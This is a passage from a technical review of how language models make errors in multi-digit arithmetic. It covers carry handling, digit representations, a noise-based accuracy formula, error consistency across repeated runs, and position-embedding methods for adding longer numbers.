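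To test this, Baeumel and colleagues trained simple classifiers, called probes, to predict the answer's digits from a model's internal vectors just before it wrote the first digit. In Mistral-7B and Google's Gemma-2-9B, the probes were noticeably more accurate on the tens digit than on the units digit, which they predicted correctly less than 24 percent of the time. The researchers conclude that the models ignore the units at this point.

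That conclusion is too strong, because the model needs only the carry from the units, not the units digit itself. Someone who knew only the carry would get the units digit right just 19 percent of the time, by guessing 0 if there is a carry and 9 if there isn't. The model could therefore get the carry right every time despite a low score for the units digit.

The better test uses five sets of 100 sums, and each set has a different carry pattern. The table shows how often the models got the hundreds digit right.

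| Carry pattern | Example | One-column prediction | Mistral-7B | Gemma-2-9B | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No carry | 231 + 124 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 98% |
| Units carry stops at the tens | 236 + 125 | 100% | 100% | 99% | 96% |
| Carry starts in the tens | 252 + 163 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 99% |
| Units carry passes through the tens | 246 + 155 | 50% | 77% | 94% | 68% |
| Tens add up to 9, no carry | 256 + 142 | 50% | 71% | 80% | 75% |

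The three models have trouble in exactly the two predicted cases, but they are more accurate than predicted. A model that ignored the units couldn't tell these two cases apart. Assuming a carry more often would raise its accuracy in one case and lower it equally in the other, so its average over the two would stay at 50 percent. The three models average from about 72 to 87 percent, so they must all make some use of the units.

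### Checking the predicted accuracy

Baeumel and colleagues also predict how often a model should get the first digit right on random sums. Two digits can add up to anything from 0 to 18, and the model has to guess only when the total is 9, so they calculate an accuracy of (18 + 0.5)/19 = 97.4 percent. This treats all 19 totals as equally likely, but with random digits a total of 9 comes up 10 percent of the time, so the expected accuracy is 95 percent.

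The first version of the paper described 97.4 percent as an almost exact match. Baeumel and colleagues had measured 97.1 percent for an older model, Gemma-7B, and 94.6 percent for Mistral-7B, or 98.0 and 97.5 percent with a worked example in the prompt. The later version uses the two Gemma-2 models instead of Gemma-7B, and its results are further apart:

| Model | No example in the prompt | One example |
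|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 92.2% | 94.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 94.0% | 96.2% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 98.8% | 99.2% |

The close numerical fit does not hold. The prediction is meant to be an upper limit, but Gemma-2-9B exceeds both the original and corrected figures.

The prediction does better at describing what happens with more operands, because larger carries make more column totals ambiguous. In 186 + 261 + 198 + 256, the tens add up to 28, so the carry into the hundreds could be 2 or 3 depending on the units. For *k* operands, from two to ten, the corrected prediction simplifies to

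accuracy = 1 − (k − 1)/20

This gives 85 percent for four operands and 55 percent for ten, compared with 87.8 and 55.5 percent in the paper. The measured accuracy of the first digit falls in roughly the same way, but the models do worse than predicted with about eight or more operands.

The way a model splits numbers into tokens affects which digits it gets wrong. Meta's Llama-3-8B writes a three-digit answer as a single token, and it got at least 99 percent of the hundreds digits right in all five sets above. With six-digit operands, the answer took two tokens, and accuracy dropped sharply at the last digit of the first token if a carry had to pass through an extra column, as in 111,382 + 111,634. This fits the off-by-one errors that Singh and Strouse found at the ends of tokens.

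The larger Llama-3-70B showed a similar drop. It got that digit right in 79 percent of sums without carries, 67 percent with a carry from the next column, and 48 percent with a carry from one column further. The fall from 79 to 67 percent suggests that it also sometimes mishandled carries it should have been able to detect.

Gemma-2-9B does use information from the next column, as an experiment by Baeumel and colleagues shows. They gave the model 347 + 231, whose answer begins with 5, but replaced the activity of certain neurons with their activity during 347 + 482, where the tens produce a carry. The probability of writing 5 fell by 49.6 percentage points, and that of writing 6 rose by 48.8. Other parts of the model could still pass on carries from further away. *How do autoregressive transformers solve full addition?* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that a few attention heads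 in the middle layers control carrying and that each handles carries of a different length.

### Carries that are nearly ambiguous

A model that sees distant columns, but not very precisely, would explain the in-between scores better than one that looks only one column ahead. Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) propose such an account in *The Shape of Addition*. They define a "carry potential" by writing the totals of the columns to the right as a decimal:

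Φ = r₁/10 + r₂/100 + r₃/1000 + …

Here r₁ is the total of the next column, r₂ is the total of the column after that, and so on. The correct carry is Φ rounded down. For the hundreds digit of 147 + 255, Φ is 0.9 + 0.12 = 1.02, so the carry is 1. For 256 + 142, Φ is 0.9 + 0.08 = 0.98, so the carry is 0. In cases like these, a small error in a model's estimate of Φ can easily produce the wrong carry.

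Wen and colleagues tested this on Qwen3-4B, an open model from Alibaba, with 10,000 sums of three ten-digit numbers. Off-by-one errors were common when Φ was close to a whole number and rare when it was about halfway between two. A model of random estimation errors with a standard deviation of 0.05 fitted the error rates fairly well (R² = 0.80).

An error of this size would give 68 percent accuracy on the difficult set in the table where a units carry passes through the tens, and 76 percent on the difficult set with no carry. Gemma-2-2B scored 68 and 75 percent. The close match may be luck, because the error size comes from a different model and a different task. Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B did better on the carry set, which should have been harder. But the account explains why these sums can be difficult for a model without reducing it to guessing.

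Carries also seem to be the main weakness in Qwen3-4B. Combining the column total decoded from the model's vectors with the true carry gave 96.0 percent of digits right, while combining the true column total with the decoded carry gave 90.5 percent. If the account is right, we can predict which digits are at risk and that the wrong ones will usually be off by one, but not which of the at-risk digits will be wrong.

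Multiplication errors don't fit this account. Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026) tested it on two-digit products in *Close enough?*, and the account predicted Qwen3.5-2B's error rates less accurately than a constant error rate would.

Another pattern appeared in a larger set of 16,991 products, with operands of up to four digits. When Qwen3.5-2B got the tens digit wrong, the wrong digit had the same parity (odd or even) as the right one 92.7 percent of the time. Random wrong digits would match 44 percent of the time, because four of the nine possible wrong digits have the same parity as the right one. In the two highest columns, most errors were off by one instead.

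One model's error pattern doesn't reliably predict another's. The parity pattern was much weaker in two other small Qwen models, at 69.5 and 67.9 percent, and absent in the Llama and Gemma models tested. Llama and Gemma were also much less accurate, so Bolton and colleagues can't tell whether these models represent numbers differently or their answers were mostly guesses.

### Numbers as separate digits

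Large models often get one digit wrong and the others right, even when this puts the answer far from the correct value. When asked for 132 + 238 + 324 + 139, which is 833, a model is more likely to answer 633 or 823 than 831 or 834, according to Levy and Geva (2025) in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*. When Llama-3-8B added four to eight numbers, about 80 percent of its wrong answers had only one wrong digit. In sums of seven numbers, most wrong answers were off by a multiple of 10 or 100.

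Levy and Geva argue that a large language model stores a number as separate digits rather than as a quantity. They trained probes to map each digit to a point on a circle, like the hours on a ten-hour clock. On numbers they hadn't been trained on, the probes recovered every digit 91 percent of the time in Llama-3-8B and 92 percent in Mistral-7B. Probes that read the whole number as a single point on a circle succeeded at most 1 percent of the time.

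Changing these representations changed the answer exactly as intended in 10 to 15 percent of cases, compared with 0.1 percent for a random replacement. For instance, moving the tens digit halfway around its circle in "375 + 0 =" should change the answer from 375 to 325. The model evidently uses the circles, but it may also store the number in other ways.

The errors themselves are weaker evidence, because a wrong carry, like a misread digit, usually changes only one digit of the answer. A wrong carry puts the answer off by 10 or 100, so an error of that size could have either cause. An answer like 633, whose hundreds digit is off by two, fits a misread digit better.

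A model that reads each digit separately may not use a single procedure to add them. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) traces arithmetic in language models to a sparse set of neurons that each respond to a particular pattern of inputs. The model gets the right answer by combining many of these partial rules, which the paper calls a "bag of heuristics". If large models add this way, there may be no single formula for all their wrong answers.

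### Swapping the operands and replacing the digits

Someone who knows how to add should get the same answer for A + B and B + A, and should still be able to add when the digits are replaced with new symbols. Yan, Lu and colleagues (2025) tested large language models on both in *Do Large Language Models Truly Grasp Addition?*, using numbers of up to 20 digits.

Some Llama and Qwen models with seven or eight billion parameters added two numbers correctly in one order but incorrectly in the other for about 20 percent of pairs. This doesn't show that they failed to learn the rule that A + B equals B + A, because a model that made random errors would fail the test just as often. Llama-3.1-8B got 43 percent of sums right. If its errors on the two orders were unrelated, it would answer A + B correctly and B + A incorrectly for about 25 percent of pairs.

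Replacing digits with other symbols had a much larger effect. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy fell from 99.8 to 7.5 percent, and DeepSeek-V3's fell from 98.9 to 16.1 percent. The models' skill depends on familiar digits, but the task also required them to translate every symbol as well as add.

Yan and colleagues report that accuracy often falls for operands of four to six digits and recovers at eight to ten, which they take as a sign that models memorize patterns for particular lengths. Their detailed figures for Qwen2.5-7B show little such recovery. Accuracy falls from 95.1 percent at four digits to 89.3 at six, 83.7 at eight and 79.3 at ten, then stays almost level up to 13 digits before falling further.

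### Sums of up to 100 digits

In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) at Google gave leading models sums with numbers from 1 to 100 digits long. Each model got 100 sums at every length and was asked for just the answer. Without tools, every model became much less accurate as the numbers got longer, and most already made a noticeable number of errors at 20 digits.

When Gemini 2.5 Pro could run code, it usually calculated the sum with a short Python script and did far better. It still made a few errors when it miscopied the result or didn't run code.

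Two kinds of error accounted for most of the wrong answers. One was misalignment, in which the model adds the numbers as if one of them were shifted sideways. For 555555 + 123456, a shift of one place gives 5555550 + 123456 = 5679006 instead of 679011. An answer counted as misaligned if its first six digits matched such a sum, which would happen by chance only about 0.002 percent of the time.

In a close carry error, the first wrong digit is off by one because the model carried from a column that added up to 9 or failed to carry from one that added up to 10. If the first wrong digit were random, only about 2 percent of wrong answers would meet this condition.

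| Model | Errors that are misalignments or close carries | Digits per token | Most common slip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92.4% | 1 | 1 place |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 87.9% | Up to 3 | 3 places |
| GPT-4o | 77.5% | Up to 3 | 3 places |
| GPT-5 | 62.9% | Up to 3 | Varies |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60.4% | 1 | 1 place |
| Gemma 3 27B | 55.6% | 1 | 1 place |

Most of Claude's errors were close carries, while Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 mostly misaligned the numbers. Some models also produced runaway answers, which were at least 50 percent too long and sometimes thousands of digits long.

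When models misalign digits, the shift usually equals the number of digits in a full token. GPT-5 was more accurate when the number of digits was a multiple of three, so that every token was full. It could do better on 60-digit numbers than on 59-digit ones, although shorter numbers were easier overall. Models that use single-digit tokens tended to make more misalignment errors.

The close carries only partly match the cases that are difficult for a model that looks one column ahead. Bie and colleagues include the incoming carry in the column total, so they count digits that add up to 8 with an incoming carry, or to 10 without one, as well as digits that add up to 9. With random digits, these 8s and 10s make up nearly half of all close carries. A model that looked only one column ahead would get a 10 right, so separate error rates for these sums would show how well the one-column account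 fits.

When a model gets a close carry wrong, which one it gets wrong looks largely random. The researchers selected sums with exactly 15 close carries, typically about 75 digits long, and counted how many of those carries each model got right before its first carry error. The results were often close to what one would expect if every close carry had the same independent chance of failing. If that chance were 2 percent, for example, a model would get all 15 right in 74 percent of sums. The fit was best for Gemma 3 27B, while several other models were less likely to fail at the last close carry.

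These results are for models released in 2024 and 2025. The makers of those models have since released stronger ones, so we can't infer from these results how accurately the newest models add 100-digit numbers without tools.

### Do large models drop the leading digits?

The rule from small models has not been shown to apply to large ones, and several results suggest that it does not. GPT-3.5 got the first three digits right even when it got the fourth wrong. Qwen3.5-2B's wrong answers in multiplication were off by only 1.1 percent on average, which would be impossible if it regularly ignored the leading digits of the operands. Close carry errors also leave most of the answer correct.

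But these results don't rule out that large language models drop digits when numbers are long enough. GPT-3.5 and Qwen3.5-2B may have been trained on many numbers of the tested lengths. In the 100-digit test, more than a third of GPT-5's errors were neither misalignments nor close carries. Ignoring the first digit of an operand would usually produce an error in this remaining group.

Some errors that look like misalignments may come from the model dropping a digit of an input. If a model drops the last digit of 123456, it computes 555555 + 12345 = 567900, which has the same first six digits as the misaligned sum 5679006. Dropping a whole three-digit token would look like a misalignment of three places. Lee and colleagues' small model, trained without padding, made similar errors, dropping digits from the end or middle of a number.

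To separate these possibilities, Bie and colleagues could compare each wrong answer they already have with the exact sums that would result from dropping digits at the start, in the middle or at the end.

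## Could the errors be accumulated noise instead?

A long calculation gives a model many chances to make small errors, so accuracy could fall with length even if the errors follow no rule. Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, turn this idea into a formula for accuracy as a function of length, with only two adjustable parameters. The formula fits most of their results well and is a serious alternative to the rules in the previous sections.

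### From small errors to a wrong digit

The account covers tasks that use a small set of symbols and need only a few of them at each step. Column addition, for example, needs two digits and a carry, and a model should ignore everything else. Raju and Netrapalli propose that large language models also pay a little attention to irrelevant tokens, and that the resulting errors add up over a long input. They make four assumptions:

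- The model behaves like an ideal transformer that always solves the task, except that its weights are slightly off. These weights are the same at every length.
- Before each token, the model's output vector differs from the ideal one by an error vector. The model writes a wrong token exactly when this vector is longer than a threshold τ.
- The largest error vector in an answer has q components, one for each direction in which the model could plausibly go wrong. Over all possible inputs, each component follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance v.
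- The variance grows with the square of the length c, so v = σ²c².

The second assumption explains why short calculations are nearly always right: choosing a token works like rounding, so an error below the threshold disappears. The fourth assumption means the small errors push in the same direction. If they were independent, they would partly cancel, and the variance would grow only in proportion to c. Raju and Netrapalli suggest that a model that makes poor use of position information repeatedly processes the same few symbols and makes the same small error each time.

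A simpler noise model gives every digit the same independent chance r of being wrong, so an answer with c digits is right with probability (1 − r)^c. Raju and Netrapalli reject this noise model because it fits their data poorly. An arithmetic model uses the same attention weights throughout its answer, so one misread token can affect many digits.

### The formula

An answer is right if even its largest error stays below the threshold. The squared length of that error is a sum of q squared normal variables, which leads to

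accuracy = γ(q/2, q/(2rc²)) / Γ(q/2)

where r = qσ²/τ². The function γ(s, x) is the integral of t^(s−1)·e^(−t) from 0 to x, and Γ(s) is the same integral from 0 to infinity.

The average squared error is rc² times the squared threshold, so the two are equal when c = 1/√r. Accuracy falls around that length, and a larger q makes the fall steeper.

For q = 2, the formula simplifies to

accuracy = 1 − e^(−1/(rc²))

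With r = 0.0001, the average squared error reaches the squared threshold at length 100. Accuracy is about 98 percent at length 50, 63 percent at 100 and 22 percent at 200.

For very long inputs, x is small and e^(−t) is close to 1 over the whole integral, so γ(s, x) is close to x^s/s. This gives

accuracy ≈ (q/(2rc²))^(q/2) / Γ(q/2 + 1)

Accuracy depends on length through the factor (c^−2)^(q/2), so it falls in proportion to c^−q. With q = 2, doubling the length cuts accuracy to about a quarter, for example from 6.1 percent at length 400 to 1.6 percent at length 800. The paper's main text gives an exponent of −2q, which would cut accuracy to a sixteenth. This appears to be a mistake, since the expansion in the paper's appendix leads to −q.

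### Eight tasks

Raju and Netrapalli tested the formula on Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1, using about 200,000 different prompts. All three models could reason in writing before answering. Each model usually got 200 prompts at each length. For each fit, the table gives the length 1/√r, then q.

| Task | Gemini 2.5 Flash | DeepSeek R1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversing a list | 61 / 4.2 | 66 / 4.2 | 141 / 1.8 |
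| Repeated multiply-and-add | 102 / 13.9 | 45 / 2.8 | 132 / 1.0 |
| Best sum of non-adjacent numbers | 88 / 11.1 | 51 / 4.2 | 82 / 13.6 |
| Tower of Hanoi moves | 62 / 3.2 | 34 / 3.4 | 115 / 3.0 |
| Plain addition | 16 / 1.5 | 16 / 2.3 | Formula fails |
| Addition with a fixed algorithm | 24 / 3.5 | 32 / 3.1 | 21 / 0.56 |
| Binary addition | 11 / 9.5 | 15 / 5.2 | 14 / 8.1 |
| Multiplication by 7869 | 7 / 2.5 | 8 / 5.5 | 11 / 4.8 |

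The curves follow the data closely in nearly every case, though the formula overestimates how well Flash reverses short lists. The prompt for the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between pegs, included a complete method for finding each move. Accuracy still collapsed on long sequences of moves, so the models can't have failed for lack of a method.

The good fits are weaker evidence for the mechanism behind the formula. Each curve has one number for where accuracy falls and another for how steeply, and many other S-shaped curves could probably fit the same points. Raju and Netrapalli chose the normal distribution for simplicity. They also found that variance proportional to c fits as well on average as variance proportional to c². The data therefore don't show whether the small errors reinforce each other or partly cancel.

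They prefer c² because it gives smaller values of q, which they can interpret as the number of plausible wrong tokens. But binary addition doesn't match this interpretation. A wrong bit can have only one value and a wrong decimal digit can have nine, yet q is between 5 and 10 for binary addition and about 2 for the successful decimal fits.

A better test of the mechanism is to help the model find the right digits. Raju and Netrapalli had Flash rewrite each number as a polynomial, such as 3x² + 6x + 5 for 365, which labels each digit with its column. This raised the length 1/√r for multiplication from 7 to 16 digits and made Flash more accurate than Pro was with the ordinary prompt. The result supports the idea that attention to the wrong digits causes errors. However, the new prompt also changed the procedure and included an instruction to check the conversion carefully, so the labels may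 not account for all of the improvement.

### Gemini 2.5 Pro on plain addition

The formula fails completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro on plain addition, where accuracy varies erratically with length. Raju and Netrapalli suspect that Pro uses different algorithms for numbers of different lengths. That would violate their first assumption, because no single set of slightly wrong weights could then describe the model at every length.

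To test this, they instructed the model to split both numbers into digits, reverse the lists, pair the digits, add each pair, handle the carries and reverse the result. They left the word "addition" out of the prompt to make the model less likely to fall back on a method it had already learned. Pro's accuracy then followed the formula.

This makes the explanation plausible, but the new prompt also made Pro write out every intermediate step, which could have smoothed the curve for other reasons. Sorting Pro's original answers by the method it used would be a more direct test. The fitted q of 0.56 is also hard to interpret, since q counts the directions in which a model can go wrong and should be a whole number.

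The formula always predicts lower accuracy for longer inputs, so it can't describe a model that does better on some longer numbers than on shorter ones, as GPT-5 did when the number of digits was a multiple of three.

### What a smooth curve can hide

A good fit to average accuracy doesn't show that individual errors are unpredictable. Suppose a model fails on 50-digit sums exactly when the last two digits of the first operand are 98 or 99, on 100-digit sums when they are 63 or more, and on 200-digit sums when they are 22 or more. Its accuracy would be 98, 63 and 22 percent, just as in the example with q = 2, but we could predict every failure.

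An average can even have a different shape from every curve that goes into it. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) gives an example from repeated attempts at the same problems. For any single problem, the chance that all attempts fail shrinks exponentially with the number of attempts. The average over many problems shrinks much more slowly, as a power law, because a few problems are very hard.

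Raju and Netrapalli's account allows for errors that follow rules. They define the simplified model by the answer that a large language model gives to each possible input, so the "noise" varies between sums, but repeating a sum always produces the same error. This is a simplification for models that reason before answering, because a random choice early in the reasoning can change everything after it.

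Their wrong answers may contain patterns too. In their conference slides, Raju and Netrapalli show a model answering 9627541239 + 2928938366 with 12556479065 instead of 12556479605, swapping two neighbouring digits. If both digits were wrong at random, they would form a swap only one time in 81. A single example proves little, but a swap is the kind of error we might expect from a model that attends to the wrong position.

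In the 100-digit test described in the previous section, 92 percent of Gemini 2.5 Pro's wrong answers were misalignments or close carry errors. A model's accuracy is a poor guide to how regular its errors are. In the multiplication tests of Bolton and colleagues, the smaller Qwen3.5 model was more accurate overall than the larger one, at 60.8 against 56.4 percent, but its wrong tens digits had the right parity much less often.

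Noise can also produce predictable errors, such as the off-by-one errors that Wen and colleagues found near ambiguous carries. They suggest that attention spread thinly over a long input is one source of the noise. They shifted the model's internal vectors towards a higher or lower carry. The digit changed after a shift of 0.1 to 0.3 for vectors already near the boundary between two carries, and after about 0.5 for the others. Averaging over all sums of a given length, as Raju and Netrapalli do, would hide this pattern.

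### Errors that build on earlier errors

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tested whether the chance of an error at each step stays constant during a long task. They gave models a list of words, each paired with a number, then showed them one word per turn and asked for a running total. If accuracy per step were a constant p, the chance of getting t steps right would be p^t. A model with 99 percent accuracy per step would then have an even chance of completing about 69 steps without an error.

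The models did much worse than their first steps suggested. Qwen3-32B was almost perfect on the first step, but its chance of a flawless run fell below 50 percent within 15 turns. Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with a history containing a chosen share of errors. Even with a perfect history, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, and it fell further as they added errors. Earlier errors did not reduce accuracy in this way for models that reasoned before answering.

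These results support Raju and Netrapalli's rejection of constant, independent errors. But if a model never corrects itself, the effect of earlier mistakes can't explain the accuracy curves, because the first mistake already makes the answer wrong. The decline in accuracy even when the history has no mistakes is more relevant, and accumulated attention errors could be one cause of it.

### Consistent and inconsistent errors

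Running a model many times on the same question can separate errors that repeat from errors that don't. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, do this with the standard decomposition

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the error in the model's average answer, and variance is how much individual answers scatter around that average. The main measure, error-incoherence, is the share of the total error that comes from variance.

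For example, suppose a model gives one particular wrong answer with probability p and is otherwise right. If we represent each answer as a vector with a 1 for the chosen option and 0 for the others, and use squared error, bias² is 2p² and the variance is 2p(1 − p). The variance's share of the total error is therefore 1 − p. Two models that are both right 90 percent of the time can have different shares. The share is 0 if the model always fails on the same ten sums out of a hundred, and 90 percent if it has a one in ten chance of failing on each sum.

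Hägele and colleagues took at least 30 samples per question on science questions, programming tasks and safety tests. The models included Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family. The share of error due to variance rose with the length of the reasoning or the number of actions. It was also higher in longer attempts than in shorter attempts at the same question, though the two groups were about equally accurate. The errors of larger Qwen3 models were more consistent on easy questions, but not on the hardest ones.

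None of these tests involved adding long numbers, but the trend fits the idea that noise builds up during long reasoning. The cause of the trend is less clear. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* points out that a long argument could justify more of the available answers than a short one, in which case the extra variance would come from the questions rather than the models. This is a fair objection to comparing attempts at the same question, which was meant to rule out differences in difficulty as the cause.

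The word "incoherence" also caused confusion. Replying to *Anthropic's hot mess paper overstates its case*, one of the researchers said that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be more precise. Another agreed that a broken model would count as perfectly coherent if it always gave the same answer.

We therefore can't use this measure alone to determine whether errors are systematic in the sense used here, because every error counts as bias when a model decodes greedily.

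Other work finds that reasoning makes errors more consistent. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) reports this for repeated samples from models with fixed weights. *Not All Test-Time Compute Is Evidence* (2026) measures the share of wrong samples that give the most common wrong answer. For many questions this share was 100 percent, and it tended to increase with model size.

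These findings may conflict less than they appear to. If a model is right 60 percent of the time and gives the same wrong answer the other 40 percent, its wrong answers are perfectly concentrated, but its variance share is 60 percent. We can predict which wrong answer such a model will give, but not when it will give it.

### Single passes and long reasoning

Noise and rules may explain different failures. In the padded sums of Xu and colleagues, three-digit and four-digit operands take the same number of tokens. Noise that accumulates over tokens would affect both equally, so it can't explain why their small addition models failed on every four-digit sum.

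The truncation formula is no better at explaining Raju and Netrapalli's results. It predicts a sudden drop just beyond the trained length, but their models lost accuracy gradually. Their models also wrote out intermediate steps, which lets a model split a long calculation into short, familiar steps. Sinha and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V3 could not keep the running total for even four steps when it had to answer immediately, while R1, its reasoning counterpart, managed more than 100 steps.

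It therefore seems likely that rules cause most of the errors when a model must answer an unfamiliar kind of input in a single pass, and that noise matters more when it carries out many familiar steps. The division isn't strict, because familiar steps can also have systematic errors.

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) found both random and systematic errors in single moves of the Tower of Hanoi. In two runs of GPT-4.1 mini on the same 10,000 moves, no move failed both times. The error rate was roughly one in a thousand, so the runs would have shared about ten errors if the same moves always failed. Most of the errors were therefore random. But over the full million moves, more moves failed twice in a row than would be expected if errors were independent, and one move needed 18 rounds of voting before an answer won the vote.

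Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, found much stronger patterns in arithmetic word problems. They varied the names and numbers in each problem and counted a failure only if the most common answer over several runs was wrong. For one problem about coloured balls, 82 percent of gpt-oss-20b's failures contained the fraction 2/7. In one case, the model worked out 2/7 of 84 as 12 instead of 24. The failures became more concentrated with more runs per vote, because voting removed more of the random errors.

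### How to tell noise from a rule

Raju and Netrapalli's 200,000 prompts cover many lengths but weren't designed to repeat the same inputs, so the accuracy curves can't distinguish between the two explanations. A better experiment would take 1,000 sums of the same length and run each one 30 times. Suppose average accuracy is 63 percent. If every sum has the same chance of failure in every run, nearly all will come out right between 11 and 27 times. If the input alone decides the outcome, 630 sums will be right every time and the other 370 wrong every time.

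The result would probably fall in between, which is easy to misread. *MortarBench* (2026), a test of AI agents on mortgage applications, gave models two versions of the documents for each question. A baseline Gemini model was 10.7 times as likely to get the second version wrong if it had got the first wrong. The paper attributes most errors to consistent false beliefs. But a mixture of easy and hard questions can produce a similar ratio even if every failure is random. If a model fails half the time on a tenth of the questions and one percent of the time on the rest, the ratio is about 12. A high ratio shows that some inputs are harder than others, but not that the model has a fixed wrong answer for them.

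The next step would be to compare the wrong answers that different runs give to each sum that often fails. If most runs give the same wrong answer, researchers can use half of the sums to look for a formula that produces these answers. They then need to test it on the other half, because someone who tries enough formulas will eventually find one that fits the sums used in the search.

A model that decodes greedily gives the same answer every time, so repeated runs can't show whether its errors are noise. Researchers could instead swap digit pairs for others with the same sum, such as 3 + 5 for 4 + 4, in many columns at once. This leaves the column totals, the carries and the right answer unchanged. If the errors come from a rule based on carries, the wrong answers should also stay the same, but if they come from small amounts of attention to irrelevant digits, the model should fail on a different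 set of sums.

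## Do methods that extend models to longer numbers remove the systematic errors?

Several methods let small models add numbers far longer than any in their training data, in some cases with hardly any errors. These models use the extra digits instead of dropping them. But most of the methods work only up to a new, longer length, and few papers describe the wrong answers that remain.

### Relative embeddings and a few long examples

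In 2023, *Length Generalization in Arithmetic Transformers* reported tests of models trained on sums of up to five digits. None of the models with absolute position embeddings could add ten-digit numbers. Among those with relative position embeddings, the best design in the main comparison averaged 98 percent accuracy on 15-digit sums, but its accuracy fell sharply by 20 digits.

How well a model handled longer numbers also depended on its design in ways that are hard to explain. Increasing the model's size cut accuracy at 15 digits from 97 to 47 percent in an ordinary transformer, but raised it from 31 to 98 percent in a transformer that applies the same layer repeatedly.

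Relative embeddings did little for multiplication, but priming, which adds a few long examples to the training data, worked much better. The training set had 5,000 products of a number with up to five digits and a number with up to three. When 50 of these had a 35-digit first number instead, the model became almost perfect at multiplying when the first number had either 5 or 35 digits. Training on short products first and long ones afterwards required about 1,000 long examples, and the model could then no longer multiply short numbers.

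Priming includes the target length in the training data, so it isn't length extrapolation in the strict sense. It also leaves systematic errors at lengths missing from the priming examples. A model primed only with 35-digit numbers didn't learn any of the other lengths beyond five digits, and a model primed only with even lengths failed at odd ones. It took 500 examples, covering every length from 6 to 35 digits, to get more than 95 percent accuracy at all of them.

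For the model primed with even lengths, the number of digits therefore predicts which products it gets wrong. The paper doesn't report the model's wrong answers, so we can't tell whether the model treats a 33-digit number as if it had 32 or 34 digits.

### One recipe, very different models

In early 2024, Zhou and colleagues combined four techniques. They reversed the numbers and used FIRE, a relative embedding that roughly scales each distance by the length of the text so far. During training, they drew position numbers at random from a wide range. They also put a letter in front of each digit to mark its column, so that 42 + 39 = 81 becomes a4b2+a3b9=a8b1 (before reversal).

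Without the letters, models trained on ten digits often made errors in 11-digit sums by adding digits next to the correct ones, similar to the misalignments in large language models. Writing matching digits side by side to prevent this only moved the errors to neighbouring positions in the answer.

The best of ten models trained on numbers of up to 40 digits could add 100-digit numbers almost perfectly, but the others varied widely. The models differed only in their starting weights, and all ten had a training loss close to zero and perfect accuracy at the trained lengths. *Transformers Can Do Arithmetic with the Right Embeddings* (McLeish, Bansal and colleagues, 2024) later summarized the results as ranging from near-perfect accuracy at 100 digits to zero accuracy at 90.

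Zhou and colleagues also trained 15 models, one for each combination of three sets of starting weights and five orders of the training data. The order made a large difference to accuracy on long sums even when the starting weights were the same, although some starting weights gave good results in almost any order. Accuracy also rose and fell during a single run. A model ten times larger was no more consistent, and stronger regularization (methods that discourage overfitting) helped only slightly.

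How a model handles numbers longer than those it was trained on depends on chance in training. Even if each model follows a consistent rule, another model trained the same way, or a later checkpoint of the same run, may follow a different one.

The direct evidence for such individual rules is thin. It includes the checkpoints mentioned earlier that made errors at particular positions. Outside two runs that failed almost completely, more than 90 percent of wrong answers had just one wrong digit. Zhou and colleagues suggest that these errors may be random lapses of attention. Models with other position encodings often ended the answer too early, which is a more obvious systematic error.

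### The same label for matching digits

Later in 2024, two groups independently gave digits of the same place value the same position label. In 349 + 705 = 1054, the tens digits 4, 0 and 5 would share a label, so the model doesn't have to infer from slots or distances which digits belong together. Both groups started the labels at a random number in each training example or batch, to train the high labels that long numbers need.

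McLeish and colleagues call their version Abacus Embeddings. Their models, trained on numbers of up to 20 digits for one day on a single graphics processor, reached up to 99 percent accuracy on 100-digit sums. In another experiment, all five models got at least 95 percent of 120-digit sums right, so results don't have to vary as much between runs as they did with the earlier recipe.

However, the labels set a new limit. If the starting label is at most *k* and the training numbers have at most *n* digits, the highest label on any operand digit in training is

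k + n − 1

Labels start from 1 in the test, so this is also the longest operand for which the model has trained labels. For the 120-digit experiment, *k* was 101 and *n* was 20, which gives 120.

With *k* = 175 and *n* = 40, the limit is 214, and McLeish and colleagues found that models already had trouble using label 214. They explain that the highest labels rarely occur in training. An operand digit gets label 214 only if the labels start at 175 and the number has 40 digits, which happens in about one training sum in 3,500. Raising *k* and training for longer raises the limit, but one can still calculate it from *k* and *n* before training starts.

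The paper reports only accuracy for addition, but it describes the errors on a simpler task that tests alignment, in which the model has to copy a 1 to the same place in a longer string of zeros. Most wrong answers had one zero too many or too few.

*Position Coupling* (Cho, Cha and colleagues, 2024) used a similar labelling method but padded the numbers to equal length. The table compares how many digits its one-layer models could add with the results of Zhou and colleagues' recipe.

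| Longest numbers in training | Zhou and colleagues | Cho and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 10 digits | 10 | 70 |
| 20 digits | 25 | 135 |
| 30 digits | 45 | 200 |
| 40 digits | 100 | 200 |

The figures for Zhou and colleagues come from their best runs, while those for Cho and colleagues are the lengths at which median accuracy over eight runs was above 95 percent. The longest sums in this test had 200 digits, so the last two figures may understate what the models could do. A model trained on numbers of up to 160 digits also did well at 500 digits.

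However, Cho and colleagues chose the best version of each model by its loss on 200-digit sums, which requires having long sums to test on. This choice could matter a lot if accuracy fluctuates during training as it did for Zhou and colleagues.

Cho and colleagues also prove that one layer with two attention heads is enough to add very long numbers. If the model's vectors have length *d* (at least 21), some choice of weights can add numbers of up to

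2^⌊(d − 17)/2⌋ − 2

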